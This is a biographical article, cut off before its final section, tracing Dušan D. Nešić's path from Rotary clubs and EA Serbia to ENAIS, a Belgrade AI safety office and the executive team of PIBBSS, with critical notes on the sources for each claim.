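# Dušan D. Nešić's career from EA Serbia to the leadership of PIBBSS

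## His work before AI safety

Dušan D. Nešić is a Serbian community organizer and teacher of finance and economics who has worked since about 2022 on the administrative side of AI safety research. He co-founded EA Serbia, the national effective altruism group, and opened a shared office for AI safety researchers in Belgrade. He also ran operations at PIBBSS, a research non-profit whose initials stand for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, and in July 2024 he became one of its two executives. An unusual amount about this career is public, because people in effective altruism often post their plans, budgets and requests for money online, and Nešić did so at nearly every step. The drawback is that most of the record is in his own words. (Dušan Nešić, the microwave engineer at the University of Belgrade, is a different person.)

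### Terms and dates

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members might, for example, compare two charities by how many children each can help with the same sum. *Global development and effective altruism*, a guide for newcomers, describes a commitment to productive dialogue and good-faith argument, and members don't have to accept a creed.

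AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Many people in EA fund it or work in it, which is how someone from charity clubs could move into the field. Field-building means bringing people, money and institutions into a research field rather than doing the research. PIBBSS, for instance, tries to bring scholars from the natural and social sciences into AI safety through residencies and events. Operations is the finance, hiring, legal, event and office work that keeps an organization running. When PrincInt (PIBBSS's current name, short for Principles of Intelligence) advertised an operations job in December 2025, it described the work as roughly 60 percent event planning and 40 percent general operations.

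The most reliable dates in Nešić's career come from the EA Forum, effective altruism's main online forum, where he announced much of what he started. A funding request for the Belgrade AI Safety office on Manifund, a website where charitable projects ask for money and report progress, adds a few more claims. In *New Executive Team and Board*, his PIBBSS colleague Nora Ammann announced that she was stepping down as director and wrote that Nešić had led operations for about two years.

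| Date | Role or event | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| about 2012 | Starts building clubs and student groups (counting back from his own round figures) | Belgrade AI Safety |
| June 2022 | Publishes his first EA Forum post, on older charities | Nešić |
| about mid-2022 | Starts running operations at PIBBSS | Nora Ammann |
| October 2022 | Launches EA Serbia with Tatiana K. Nesic Skuratova | Nešić |
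| March 2023 | The European Network for AI Safety goes public; he calls himself its founder | Nešić, Belgrade AI Safety |
| about July 2023 | Becomes president of his local Rotary club | Nešić, on the EA Forum |
| October 2023 | Officially opens the Belgrade office | Nešić |
| July 2024 | Takes over PIBBSS with Lucas Teixeira | Nora Ammann |
| December 2025 | Still posts fellowships and jobs for PrincInt | Nešić |

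### Teaching, coaching and clubs in China

On his EA Forum profile, Nešić describes his earlier work as a professor of finance and economics, a trainer in confidence and public speaking, and a corporate coach for team skills and leadership. He also lists consulting and entrepreneurship in Asia and Europe, mainly in China. He writes that his charity work included growing clubs in China "from 0 to 100" (presumably members) and helping others open in new cities and universities. He describes charity work there as extremely difficult and says he did it with no funds. He writes that the ineffectiveness of charities had always bothered him and that EA was what he had been looking for.

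In a comment on someone else's post about research into the best causes within a single country, Nešić pointed out that donors often cannot give freely across borders, because a tax deduction may cover only charities that help people at home. He understood the Chinese rules to be stricter, allowing money raised in China to go only to local organizations working locally. A list of the world's most effective charities is little help to these donors, but a guide to the best causes in their own country might be useful. Nešić thought such a guide could also steer government programs and clubs such as Rotary, even if it brought in no new money.

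Nešić seems to have been used to working without a budget. He said he had spent ten years in organizations where members mostly paid for their own retreats, and that learning EA pays for them was a culture shock. But for larger conferences he favored free tickets and help with food and travel, so that people who could not otherwise afford to come could attend.

One of the few public samples of the economics Nešić teaches is a fairly standard argument he made in reply to someone who favored a market in which funds would buy good outcomes from charities. He objected that people buying something for themselves know how much they need it, whereas in the proposed market a fund has to guess what its donors want improved, a charity has to guess how much the recipients gained, and the two then compromise between their guesses. He compared this with health care, where patients pay insurers, insurers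 pay hospitals and hospitals pay doctors. Economists associate that arrangement with moral hazard (people take less care when someone else bears the cost) and adverse selection (the people most likely to need a payout are the keenest to insure). He expected charities to spend money on looking good to buyers, and those that ignored the side effects of their work to report better numbers than those that did not. He suggested that it might be better to pay the most capable people in charities and trust them, with a regulator setting standards for side effects.

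In the 2024 funding request for Belgrade AI Safety, Nešić claims about 12 years of experience building student councils, clubs, professional organizations and academic gatherings, the longest span he claims. He was explaining to donors why he was fit to advise the project, which he called "fairly low-key", and he judged this experience to be sufficient.

Nešić's own account is the only source found for his teaching, his coaching and consulting, the clubs in China, the student councils and the Rotary presidency. In his profile he names no university, employer, client or Chinese club, and he refers readers to his LinkedIn page, which is also his own account, for his more formal experience. No university, Rotary or conference page has surfaced to confirm any of it. His figures for his time in Rotary's organizations are consistent with each other. He wrote of nearly a decade in June 2022 and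 gave 12 years in 2024, which both point to a start around 2012.

### The case for older charities

In *Introduction to Non-EA International Charity Orgs.*, published on 2 June 2022, Nešić argued that EA should reach out to the kind of organization he had been part of before he found the movement. Most of his experience was in Rotaract, the branch of Rotary for people aged 18 to 30. Rotary is an international network of volunteer service clubs. At an EA conference in Prague, he had met many people who had never heard of Rotary or of similar bodies such as Lions and Kiwanis. He thought EA was missing an easy opportunity, and proposed that its members give talks to these clubs, write for their newsletters or join them.

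Nešić's argument starts from the view that people who already want to help others will learn to care about effectiveness more easily than efficient professionals will learn to care about others. A charity volunteer sees at once why helping five children is better than helping three for the same money, whereas a management consultant already understands efficiency but may need persuading about altruism. He acknowledged that AI risk and longtermism (the view that the long-run future matters greatly to what people should do now) would take longer to explain.

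Nešić's evidence is the reaction of his own former colleagues, who may have been an easy audience. *Things I learned by spending five thousand hours in non-EA charities* describes a less encouraging experience. The writer spent six months as an operations manager at a large Toronto food bank and two years in logistics at a bigger charity, and found neither very open to many EA ideas, including explicit cost-benefit reasoning. The writer also saw these charities succeed with methods that ran against EA instincts, which fits Nešić's other claim, that EA has things to learn from such charities.

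Older charities also have members sorted by town, profession and interest. Nešić suggested that an EA group in Finland could offer a talk of 15 to 20 minutes to any of about 270 Finnish and Estonian Rotary clubs, which struggle to find interesting speakers for their meetings. He wrote of organizations with "millions of members", which slightly overstates the size of Rotary alone, though it is still a very large network. In Diplomacy and Commerce's *Aleksandar Radojičić*, the governor of Rotary's district for Serbia and Montenegro counts 1.3 million members in about 35,000 clubs. In a separate comment, Nešić wanted EA to put money into groups for mid- and late-career professionals and into countries where it had no presence, with less emphasis on university groups.

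Local members bring local knowledge, which he calls by the Greek word *metis*. He gives the example of an effort against child labor in ball-sewing that left families poorer and pushed children into brick making, while international organizations celebrated it as a success from their offices in the United States. EA is too small to watch over projects in remote places, so he wants it to work with and listen to people who already live there.

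Nešić also saw potential in Rotary's money. Its charitable arm, the Rotary Foundation, held a fund of more than a billion dollars, and he thought that making such an organization even 1 percent more effective would be a large gain. One percent of the $330 million in annual donations that he later cited is $3.3 million. He acknowledged that the Foundation already scored highly on Charity Navigator, an American rating service, but attributed this largely to low overheads. The Orange Times' *Rotary's Impact* supports his distinction between a high score and effectiveness. It reports that the Foundation has a perfect score, but that the rating historically emphasized finance and accountability, and that Charity Navigator was still hoping to make results half of the total. A perfect score is therefore little evidence of how much good each dollar does. It also doesn't show that the money is easy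 to redirect, and Nešić expected bigger benefits from Rotary's contacts and name recognition than from its funds.

Commenters liked the idea and argued mostly about the approach. One warned that talk of "leveraging" a charity's funds could damage EA's reputation with the charity, and advised offering money and expertise first. Nešić agreed about the framing but doubted that an offer would be enough. In his experience, offering a group money, publicity and extra attendees in return for a logo on a banner had met "militant resistance", because people suspected a hidden aim. Trust took painstaking work to build and maintain. I think this is the most useful point in the exchange, and it somewhat weakens his argument, since he had advertised outreach as low-cost.

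The same commenter doubted that older networks could add much to the charities recommended by GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness. Those charities already absorb large sums and keep their costs down, and their existing donors might lose their sense of ownership if another network moved in. Nešić answered that the world has so many underfunded problems that even doubling all charitable spending would leave plenty to fund. His answer addresses the worry about crowding but not how good the remaining opportunities are, which is the main question for an effective altruist.

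AI safety came up only in passing. When the commenter suggested that AI safety groups could advise charities on their technology, Nešić replied that the clubs might also include AI firms' investors or managers, and so offer an indirect way to influence the field.

He ended the post with a list of seven articles he meant to write. They included one on why an idle member is worse than no member, one on how the Red Cross uses first-aid courses to recruit, and one on what he considered the biggest obstacle to EA, which is that people want a warm feeling from giving and EA offers little of it. Nešić's list of EA Forum posts, which runs to 29 December 2025, contains only the one about Rotary.

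### What he took from Rotary

That article, *Learning from Non-EA orgs: Rotary and impact through local communities*, came out on 24 August 2023. By then he was working for PIBBSS and had been president of his local Rotary club for about a month. He wrote it for community builders, the people who start and run EA and AI safety groups.

Rotary clubs are in theory invitation-only. A candidate may do some community work or share professional knowledge with the club before the members vote on whether to admit them. Members pay fees, attend meetings and contribute to projects, which range from soup kitchens to free dental work. Nešić thinks the network is useful because of this selection, which lets a Rotarian assume that another Rotarian, even a stranger, gives some time and money to charity. He noticed that people with Rotary connections received him better when he wore his pin.

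To show what the network can do, he imagines two Rotarians who want to get lead out of paint in Narnia. They ask the Narnian clubs for contacts in business and government, and raise money at home. A club in a richer country matches the sum, and a Global Grant from the Rotary Foundation matches the new total, so $1,000 becomes $2,000 and then $4,000. His real example is polio, which Rotary has worked on since 1979. Besides money, that effort needed ways to get vaccines to remote places and people there to trust whoever brought them, and thousands of local members helped with both. His account gives Rotary rather too much credit, since the World Health Organization, UNICEF and national governments were also central to the campaign.

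He drew two conflicting lessons for EA. Selective membership creates trust once a community is too big for word of mouth, while wide expansion puts people in place before an opportunity arises. If Spain is about to vote on octopus farming, he wrote, EA Spain should be ready to supply local knowledge and lead the effort to stop it. He wanted to balance the two but gave no rule for doing so. His other suggestion partly avoids the problem. EA could work through Rotary clubs where it lacks a strong presence, since Rotary has spent a century building its network.

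He was franker about the drawbacks than he had been in 2022. He thought Rotary spent too much on building its own community, focused too much on local causes and rewarded visible work over effective work. He also no longer presented joining as an easy win, warning that Rotary takes commitment and "sometimes that commitment is not the most EA one". He recommended it to people who wanted to meet others outside EA and could wait for results.

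The comments contain a little evidence on whether outsiders can change what such clubs do. A former Rotaract member thought he had once got his club to send some of an event's proceeds to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity popular in EA. Another commenter, who had belonged to the junior branch of Kiwanis, remembered doing "literally random volunteering" to reach a minimum number of hours. Nešić blamed the incentives and thought young members would choose better with a budget and an experienced guide. Asked about his own influence as president, he said he hoped to bring EA's way of comparing causes into Rotary and that the Rotarians he had spoken to were keen. He promised another commenter more posts about successful cooperation "once we have them", but his EA Forum list shows none by the end of 2025.

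## EA Serbia and the European Network for AI Safety

In October 2022, four months after urging EA to reach out to Rotary clubs, Nešić announced on the EA Forum that he and Tatiana K. Nesic Skuratova were founding an EA group in Serbia. They planned a casual meeting for 9 October and, later that month, a discussion of *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill's book on longtermism. The post was mainly a way for people in or near Belgrade to get in touch, but Nešić also asked for tips on starting a group.

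He thanked Catherine Low and Amarins Veringa, two experienced EA organizers, and wrote that many other community builders had given advice and resources. In the comments, someone offered to tell him how EA Croatia had started, and he booked a meeting.

By mid-2023 EA Serbia had about 30 members. About three wanted careers in AI safety research, and another three wanted to work on policy. Nešić officially opened the Belgrade office for AI safety researchers that October. Posting as DusanDNesic on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, he mentioned that EA Serbia was translating the 2023 version of AGISF, an introductory AI safety course, into Serbian.

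It is less clear who runs EA Serbia today. When the group hosted a spring meetup in a Belgrade café for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, the contact person was neither of the founders. In August 2026, Nesic Skuratova advertised a program manager's job at Collider NYC in a post listed on the EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* page. Her work seems to have extended beyond Serbia by then, though she may not have left the group.

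### The Subotica retreats

EA Serbia and EA Hungary have held at least two retreats together near Subotica, a Serbian city close to the Hungarian border. Nesic Skuratova published an account of the second on 24 September 2024, and it appears under her name in Nešić's list of posts. She wrote it partly as a guide for other groups, so it covers costs and complaints in unusual detail.

In August 2024, 17 people from Serbia, Hungary, Romania, Russia, Kenya and the United States spent two nights at Majkin Salaš, a traditional country venue with a swimming pool, a restaurant and an open-air museum. The organizers ran an "unconference" with no program set in advance. Anyone could propose a topic, and the group voted on what to discuss next, so people who learned something in one session could propose a follow-up for the next. Popular topics included careers in EA, building local groups and ethical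 dilemmas in longtermism. People discussed topics that did not fit into the schedule over meals and on walks, where some of the most rewarding conversations happened.

The retreat cost between €150 and €200 per person, including travel, a bed in a shared room, snacks and five meals, or roughly €2,600 to €3,400 in total. No funder contributed, but some better-off participants covered part of others' costs.

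In a survey after the retreat, all respondents said they were likely to recommend it, and satisfaction with its structure was 90 percent. One participant had "finally met people in person that I had previously only interacted with online". Another enjoyed the sense of community and the company of clever people. These are good results, but they come from at most 17 people who had chosen to spend their own money on the weekend, and the survey could not show whether anyone later did anything differently. A commenter named Caleb was more optimistic about lasting effects, having seen similar events greatly change people's goals and careers.

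The complaints were mostly practical. Everyone wanted a full three days, which would have added only about €40 per person because travel made up so much of the cost. The venue was hard to reach without a car, so the organizers improvised lifts from the bus stop. The restaurant provided vegan food, but with less variety than the organizers had hoped for, and they wished they had reviewed each day's menu with the staff beforehand.

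They planned another retreat for the following year, which would include more countries and be openly advertised for the first time. In a later comment, Nešić told readers to expect an "Eastern Europe Unconference Retreat" in Subotica in August.

### Who should pay for events

The organizers encouraged other groups to try the same thing instead of waiting for a grant, since a cheap event is better than none. They admitted that it is hard to put a value on friendships made at a retreat. This is usually a serious problem in EA, because funders have to ask whether their money would do more good elsewhere. The organizers argued that the question matters less if participants pay for their own weekend.

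Nešić was used to paying for his own retreats. He expected the organizers of a small retreat to recognize who could not afford it and to help them individually, but he favored subsidies for bigger EA conferences, partly for the sake of diversity of thought.

However, someone put off by the price may never get in touch, so the organizers can't help them. This matters more once they advertise openly to strangers. As a partial solution, they were keen to try asking everyone to pay at least the cost of the program and spending the surplus on people who need it. They could do this by hand with 17 people, but they expected to need a more deliberate system as the retreats grew.

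When asked whether groups in Latin America or Southeast Asia could adapt the model, Nešić said it was easy to copy and did not depend on the region. This is probably true of the unconference, which needs little more than a room and willing participants. To work financially, the model also needs an affordable venue that people can reach and a few participants who can pay extra.

### What ENAIS was for

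People who work on AI safety outside its main centers can be isolated. Nešić has described the pull of the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the field is based, as "incredibly high" for someone living in Serbia. He found that going there two or three times a year helped somewhat and each visit gave him months' worth of getting "unstuck", but the visits also strengthened his sense of missing out.

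The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) aimed to reduce this isolation within Europe. Esben Kran (2023), in *Announcing the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS)*, presented it on 22 March 2023 as a response to the lack of contact between European groups. Kran, who co-directs the AI safety organization Apart Research, listed a website with a map of local groups, a quarterly newsletter, a database of people and organizations, events and individual career advice. The founders also hoped to help independent researchers find funding and an "employer of record", a company that formally employs someone on another organization's behalf and handles payroll and taxes. Nešić was doing this kind of operations work at PIBBSS.

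They gave two main reasons for a specifically European network. It could deal with local issues such as the EU AI Act, and its members could travel freely within the Schengen area. Serbia is outside both the EU and Schengen, so neither reason fits it especially well. The contacts were probably worth more to an organizer in Belgrade than the policy work.

At first ENAIS had no permanent staff. A "coordination board" of temporary volunteers ran it while looking for money to hire one or more directors, who would develop most of the long-term strategy with the board's guidance. Members could organize their own events under the ENAIS name.

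### Nešić's part in it

Nešić calls himself the founder of ENAIS, but the organizers thank nine people by name at the end of *Announcing the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS)*, and he is not one of them. This is weak evidence against him because the list also omits Kran, who published the announcement, and Jonathan Claybrough and Teun van der Weij, who both later sat on the board. Most likely, the organizers did not thank themselves. Nešić was therefore plausibly a founder, but calling him the founder gives him too much credit for what the organizers called a decentralized effort.

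His place on the board is better documented. Gergő Gáspár, in *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels* (2024), named Kran, Nešić and Claybrough as the board overseeing the work. By then Gáspár and Manuel Allgaier, a former director of EA Germany, were co-directors of ENAIS. They were looking for people to start a group in Brussels, which had several think tanks working on AI safety but no local group with paid staff. The new group might run courses for professionals, help start university groups and organize events. Gáspár warned that mistakes would do more harm in Brussels than in most cities because the city is important to AI policy, and he invited anyone who thought the project would be harmful to tell him.

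Nešić was still on the board in October 2025, when Gáspár was leaving to run EA UK. Gáspár and ENAIS (2025) advertised for a successor in *ENAIS is looking for an Executive Director (apply by 20th October)*. The new director would report to the board in monthly calls and need its approval for major new programs and significant expenses. So Nešić had a say over strategy and money, but the staff ran the programs. No later list of the board has turned up, so his role after October 2025 is uncertain.

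ENAIS was still small, judging by the terms of the job. The position was part-time, at 20 to 25 hours a week and €25 to €40 an hour. The first contract was for six months, which comes to about €13,000 to €26,000 in total.

### What ENAIS has done

ENAIS built much of the basic network its founders promised. It runs a directory and a map of groups, and in late 2024 it began monthly calls for European field-builders. The February 2025 newsletter, *AIS Berlin, events, opportunities and the flipped gameboard* (Gáspár, 2025), included conference dates, jobs and news of the launch of AI Safety Berlin, whose organizers were working without funding.

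Since then, most of ENAIS's visible work has been teaching and starting groups. Of the ten posts from 2025 at the top of its EA Forum profile, five promote courses and two are calls for people to found local organizations. None offers researchers the help with employment that its founders had hoped to provide. Gáspár and ENAIS cite AI Safety Dublin and the Dutch Network for AI Safety as examples of groups they helped to start, but do not mention Brussels.

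ENAIS's main program is AI Safety Collab, an introductory course it runs with local groups. The groups recruit participants and can hold meetups, while ENAIS handles applications and scheduling and trains the discussion leaders. This suits a club like EA Serbia, which might have enough interested members for a discussion group but nobody with time to run a course. The winter 2026 edition had an orientation week and four weeks of discussion in groups of five to ten.

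ENAIS counts thousands of participants in AI Safety Collab. *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (ENAIS, Lili and Dennis, 2025) reports a recent completion rate of 54 percent and an average satisfaction score of 9.5 out of 10. If that score comes mostly from people who finished, it leaves out many of those who liked the course least. ENAIS credits the program with several new local groups and with helping people early in their careers move toward AI safety, but gives no numbers for either. On 1 January 2026, ENAIS told a prospective discussion leader that it could not afford to pay facilitators for that round.

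In *Introducing Deep Dive, a 201 AI policy course*, Kambar, Rafael A and ENAIS (2025) offered a course for people who had already done an introduction. It had eight weekly sessions, each with two to four hours of reading, followed by three weeks for a project. They had tested it on one group and described the response as positive.

ENAIS credits these programs to its staff and volunteers, and Nešić seems to have mainly provided oversight since 2024. That makes it hard to say how much of the result is due to him.

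### "We GROW AI"

In an undated LessWrong comment, Nešić, posting as DusanDNesic, wrote that he had spoken about AI safety to the general public, online but mostly in person, to audiences "from students to politicians". He recommended telling them that "we GROW AI".

The phrase is meant to distinguish ChatGPT from ordinary software, which people naturally mistake it for. Programmers wrote the instructions that PowerPoint follows, so they can look for the faulty line when something goes wrong. ChatGPT's developers instead set up a training process that repeatedly adjusted an enormous number of values inside the system until its output improved, and they cannot simply look at those values to see why it gives a particular answer. Nešić thought that "grow" conveyed both how such a system is made and why its makers don't fully understand it.

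He preferred it to "black box", the usual term for a system whose inner workings are hidden, because he thought that term was technical and not widely known. "Black box" may also lead listeners to think that the company knows what is inside and is keeping it secret, whereas growing something suggests that even the grower may be surprised.

Nešić also liked that the word associates AI with genetic engineering and pharmaceuticals. He did not explain why, but people are used to the idea that a new drug needs testing because its makers cannot predict all its effects. A politician who accepts the comparison is closer to accepting tests for AI too.

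He conceded that the phrase loses some accuracy, though he thought not too much. It could suggest that AI develops by itself, when developers choose the data, decide which behavior to reward and can stop the training at any time. That would be a bad impression to give politicians, whose laws have to apply to the people making those choices. He based his claim that the phrase works on his own experience of giving talks, and did not describe how any particular audience reacted.

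## The Belgrade office for AI safety researchers

Only a handful of EA Serbia's members wanted careers in AI safety, so Nešić needed people from abroad to fill the office he opened for researchers in Belgrade. He announced a trial opening in July 2023, after an individual donor gave him three months of funding. The office officially opened on 28 October, when *AI Safety Hub Serbia Official Opening* (Nešić, 2023) invited full-time tenants to apply. He modeled the office on CEEALAR, a center in Britain that houses people doing EA work, and hoped to add housing in Belgrade if enough people came. By mid-2024 he had renamed the office from AI Safety Hub Serbia to Belgrade AI Safety (BAIS).

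The office had three rooms above a café, about 20 minutes' walk from the main square. Nešić thought it could hold 8 to 15 people, depending on how closely they sat, with space for another 20 in the café. In the comments on the Belgrade AI Safety funding request, he estimated a little more cautiously that about six people could work there comfortably and up to 14 could meet. The landlords, who also owned the café, were activists who liked the project and lowered the rent. The furniture came free with the rooms, which had no air conditioning until the summer of 2024.

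### Why Belgrade

Budapest, Prague and Lisbon are also fairly cheap and in convenient time zones. Nešić preferred Belgrade because Serbia is outside the EU and admits many people who struggle to get EU or British visas. He himself needed at least three months to get a British visa unless he paid about £250 to speed it up.

Nešić explained the Serbian entry rules in October 2023. Russian and Chinese citizens could enter without a visa for 30 days at a time, as often as they liked. They could stay indefinitely by taking a bus once a month into Bosnia, about two hours away, and he knew people who had done this for around seven years. Citizens of many other countries could stay for 90 days out of every 180. In 2024 he said each border trip took three hours and cost €25, or €300 a year. A residence permit with health and social insurance cost about €500 to set up and €300 a month in tax, or about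 €4,100 in the first year.

A reader named Nickolai Leschov asked what Nešić meant by "visa-free work privileges", because the summary of the rules he had seen covered entry but not work. Nešić answered that people could work from Serbia and have a bank account there without a residence permit. He cited no law, and permission to enter a country doesn't usually include permission to take a job in it. The entry rules may also have changed since 2023, because Serbia is a candidate for EU membership and the EU expects candidates to align their visa policies with its own.

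The first visitors are better evidence for the visa argument. Three of them came because they had to spend time outside the EU and wanted to keep working nearby. Other people were interested because medical care was much cheaper in Serbia. These needs are real, but most are temporary, and someone waiting for a visa leaves when it arrives.

Nešić also wanted to be able to expand the office quickly if another crisis drove researchers out of their countries. If it had existed in 2022, he argued, Russian and Ukrainian researchers could have gathered there while they looked for something permanent. Fifteen places would not be enough in a crisis like that. His local contacts, such as an estate agent who could find cheap housing, would probably matter more, and he could keep those without renting an office.

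His other argument was cost. On LessWrong, DusanDNesic wrote that 150,000 a year (presumably dollars) could pay for three top professors from Eastern European universities to work full time, "and be happy about it". He thought many people in the region would make good researchers but did not know about the field or what it paid. AI safety jobs were often remote, and he found the culture better than at most universities he had worked with. If he was right about salaries, the office would need to lead to only one or two such hires to repay its rent many times over.

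### Rent and tenants

The rooms cost about €550 a month, including electricity, water and internet. Nešić offered places at €150 a month, with subsidies for people who could not pay. Four paying tenants would have brought in €600, enough to cover the rooms and the weekly cleaner he wanted. That seems a modest target for an office with at least eight places. He hoped to have about five people there at any time, probably from the spring of 2024.

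Nešić never reported that many. A few months after the opening, the office had one full-time user and one new researcher, and he called the lack of other sign-ups "underwhelming". In the summer of 2024 he again mentioned one researcher who worked there most days. He does not say whether that person paid the full price, but if so, the fee covered a little over a quarter of the rent.

He had described €150 as about half the standard cost in Belgrade, which puts an ordinary desk at around €300. Renting desks elsewhere would therefore have been cheaper for one regular user and about the same for two. This comparison understates the office's value a little because it ignores short visits and events, which made up much of its use.

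### What came of it

The best results Nešić reported on Manifund concern two researchers. One worked from the office a few days a week for several months and applied to MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. When Nešić wrote his report, this person was in the hiring process at Timaeus, an AI safety research group. The other spent about two months at the office, met people in the field and later took part in the PIBBSS Fellowship. Nešić doesn't claim that the office caused either outcome, and both researchers might have done the same without it.

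A Timaeus researcher also stayed for a week and praised the office highly. EA Serbia used the rooms several times a month, and there was a monthly meeting on AI safety. Two more events and another visit fell through. Impact Ops, an operations agency for EA organizations, planned a retreat there for November 2024.

Many of these guests had some connection to the organizers. Nešić worked for PIBBSS, and Tatiana Skuratova, the main project manager according to the funding request, led recruitment at Impact Ops. At first this was deliberate, since Nešić was testing the space and had done little to advertise it. The early use is therefore weak evidence of how many strangers would have come.

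Nešić was surprised that having an office to offer gave him credibility in Serbia. Academics took him more seriously, and he had "more sway in conversation with politicians". He argued that the project would bring this benefit even with few tenants. That may be true, but a smaller room at a respectable address might have done just as well.

### Austin Chen's doubt

The office had no paid staff. Nešić had a full-time job and two board positions, and only one volunteer from EA Serbia helped, for a few hours a month. In 2024 the money for rent ran out and he covered the gap himself, warning that he could not do so for long. He had already asked the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports EA groups and similar projects, to fund the office as part of a wider EA Serbia application. The fund gave the group money for other things but refused to fund the office.

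Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, had provided the minimum Nešić asked for in 2023. He was very unsure whether the field needed new hubs, but he considered this a cheap experiment, and two people he respected seemed to have benefited from the office. Nešić replied that he did not know how much those two had used the office, which was not fully set up when they visited, and that he thought they came mainly because both could enter Serbia without a visa.

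In 2024 Chen gave another $1,100, which would have paid a little under two months' rent. He worried that small sums like this might keep the office going without letting it grow. People join a shared office largely for the company, so the first few tenants get the least out of it. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because a local AI safety community struggles to grow without an office, but an office is hard to justify without a community to use it. The post still favors new hubs, partly because people with established lives can't easily move to San Francisco or London. However, its examples are cities such as Seattle and Montreal, where many technology workers already live. The problem was probably worse in Belgrade, where the office depended on visitors who soon left.

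Nešić told Chen that he had been thinking the same. He had said earlier that he did not want many hubs, and would not have started one in Serbia without some existing interest and an extremely cheap office. He suspected that the EA Infrastructure Fund was skeptical of shared offices in general. But Fixed Point, a similar space in Prague, had recently closed, and as far as he knew this left Belgrade as the only one in Europe outside Britain. He hoped this might change the fund's mind, though it could equally have made the fund more cautious.

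He responded to the problem by asking for more money. He wanted a half-time project manager to advertise the office, review applications and run AI safety courses. He also planned a month of hackathons and shared work for 20 to 30 people in the spring of 2025. This was a sensible response to Chen, because people who arrived together would have company from the first day. But the office couldn't seat that many, so some would have had to work in the café.

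It is unclear whether any of this happened, or whether the office is still open. In a comment listed on his EA Forum profile, Nešić mentions that "our office has two" air conditioners. The comment's position in the list suggests that he wrote it after the September 2024 report on the Subotica retreat. No later sign of the office has turned up. Its sign-up form, *Register Your Interest*, states that guests are welcome until the office is full, but the form is undated and may have stayed online after the project ended.

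### The AI safety law group

A group writing an AI safety law for Serbia met in the office about once a month. Nešić called it AI Safety Law Serbia and described it as a separate project. The only help he reports the office giving it is the use of a room. In 2024 he wrote that the work was "progressing well" and hoped that Serbia would have one of the saner AI policies within a year. He thought other countries might then follow. Serbia had ties with Brussels, Washington, Moscow and Beijing, and was about to chair the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body, for three years.

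Another group, with a stronger claim to be heard, was already drafting an AI law. *AI regulation and development in Serbia*, a September 2024 newsletter from the law firm Schoenherr, reported that a working group including one of the firm's experts expected to have a final draft by spring 2025. Progress has since been slow. The law professor Šokinjov writes in *Pravni i etički principi regulisanja veštačke inteligencije* ("Legal and ethical principles of regulating artificial intelligence") that Serbia still has no comprehensive AI law. Under the national strategy for 2025 to 2030, one should be in force by the end of 2027.

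The official draft comes from a working group set up by the science ministry. NALED, a Serbian business association in the working group, says the draft is in line with the EU's AI Act. The draft sorts AI systems by risk, bans some and sets strict requirements for others before they go on the market. It would also create an AI agency and a register of high-risk systems. In a separate analysis of the draft, NALED describes independent bodies that would check high-risk systems and an expert council that would follow global trends and advise the government.

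NALED does not mention the group that met in Nešić's office, and there is no known public trace of the group after 2024. Its members may have passed their ideas to the official drafters, or they may have stopped once a second draft seemed pointless. The EU's AI Act already accounts for the main features of the official draft, so there is little reason to credit the group with them.

### Life away from the hubs

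Nešić is drawn to the San Francisco Bay Area himself, but he thinks living elsewhere has advantages. He described one in a comment on *Moving to a hub, getting older, and heading home*, an essay by someone who had left London for Melbourne. The essay warns people of about 25 that by 35, children and aging parents may change where they want to live. Nešić added that family and distance from a hub also protect people from burnout. If someone's friends and income all come from EA, a failure at work seems to threaten everything at once, and they become afraid to stop working.

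The essay tentatively estimates that the benefit of living in a hub drops quickly after the first 6 to 12 months, once people have made contacts and built enough trust to work remotely. But it also reports that the benefits of casual daily contact mostly disappear after leaving. Nešić's regular trips to the Bay Area fit both points. Such trips require money and a visa, which many of the researchers he wanted to bring to Belgrade did not have.

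Nešić also worries about countries that only import AI services. In another EA Forum comment, he argued that countries will gain from AI if they sell something it depends on, as the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands do. He expects importers to do worse, even if AI replaces none of their workers, because their firms will need AI to keep up with competitors and will pay a fee for each worker, mostly to American companies.

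Suppose a Serbian accounting firm pays €50 a month per employee for AI, and each employee gets a fifth more work done. The firm gains if its prices stay the same. But if all its rivals buy the service too, competition pushes prices down and most of the gain goes to customers, while the firm still pays €50 per employee. If those customers are Serbian, the country may still gain. Nešić's argument is therefore strongest for industries that sell most of their work abroad.

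He conceded that the fees may not matter much if open-source models stay competitive or if AI comes to need less computing power. NALED quotes Branka Rakić of the Serbian government's IT office as saying that the state already owns supercomputers. These might reduce what Serbia pays to foreign companies, but Nešić expected the real gains to go to countries that export computing power.

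## From operations to the executive team at PIBBSS

The Belgrade office was a side project for Nešić, whose full-time job was at PIBBSS, which Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ had founded in 2021. Neuroscientists, ecologists, economists and philosophers may know something useful about how minds and groups behave, but few have an obvious way into AI safety.

### What PIBBSS does

In its funding request on Manifund, PIBBSS argues that AI developers are still working by trial and error, as bridge builders once did, and need to get past that stage much faster. Many of those early bridges fell down, but engineers can now calculate how likely a bridge is to collapse under a given weight. PIBBSS expects that similar progress in AI will take several sciences, just as safe vaccines required immunology, microbiology and epidemiology.

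The cheapest of its programs is a reading group, which DusanDNesic told one applicant would run about three times a year. The next cheapest is the summer fellowship, in which researchers, most of whom have or nearly have a PhD, spend three months on a project with an AI safety mentor. PIBBSS also does "horizon scanning", roughly a search for promising people and ideas in other fields. The most expensive program is the affiliateship, which began in January 2024 and pays more established researchers for six months or longer. PIBBSS put the cost at about $50,000 per affiliate for six months.

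The neuroscientist Adam Shai is probably its best-known success. He and his colleagues studied transformers, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and found that a model's internal activity contains a kind of map of its uncertainty about the process that produces its data. Shai later founded a research organization, Simplex. PIBBSS says it greatly improved his experimental work by giving him engineering help, which scientists from theoretical fields often lack.

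Nešić joined PIBBSS near the end of its first fellowship, held in the summer of 2022, or after it. Ammann's "about two years" in July 2024 suggests he started that summer, but according to the Manifund request, which is more exact, he had led operations since the autumn of 2022. He therefore started at PIBBSS at about the time he launched EA Serbia.

### The 2023 fellowship

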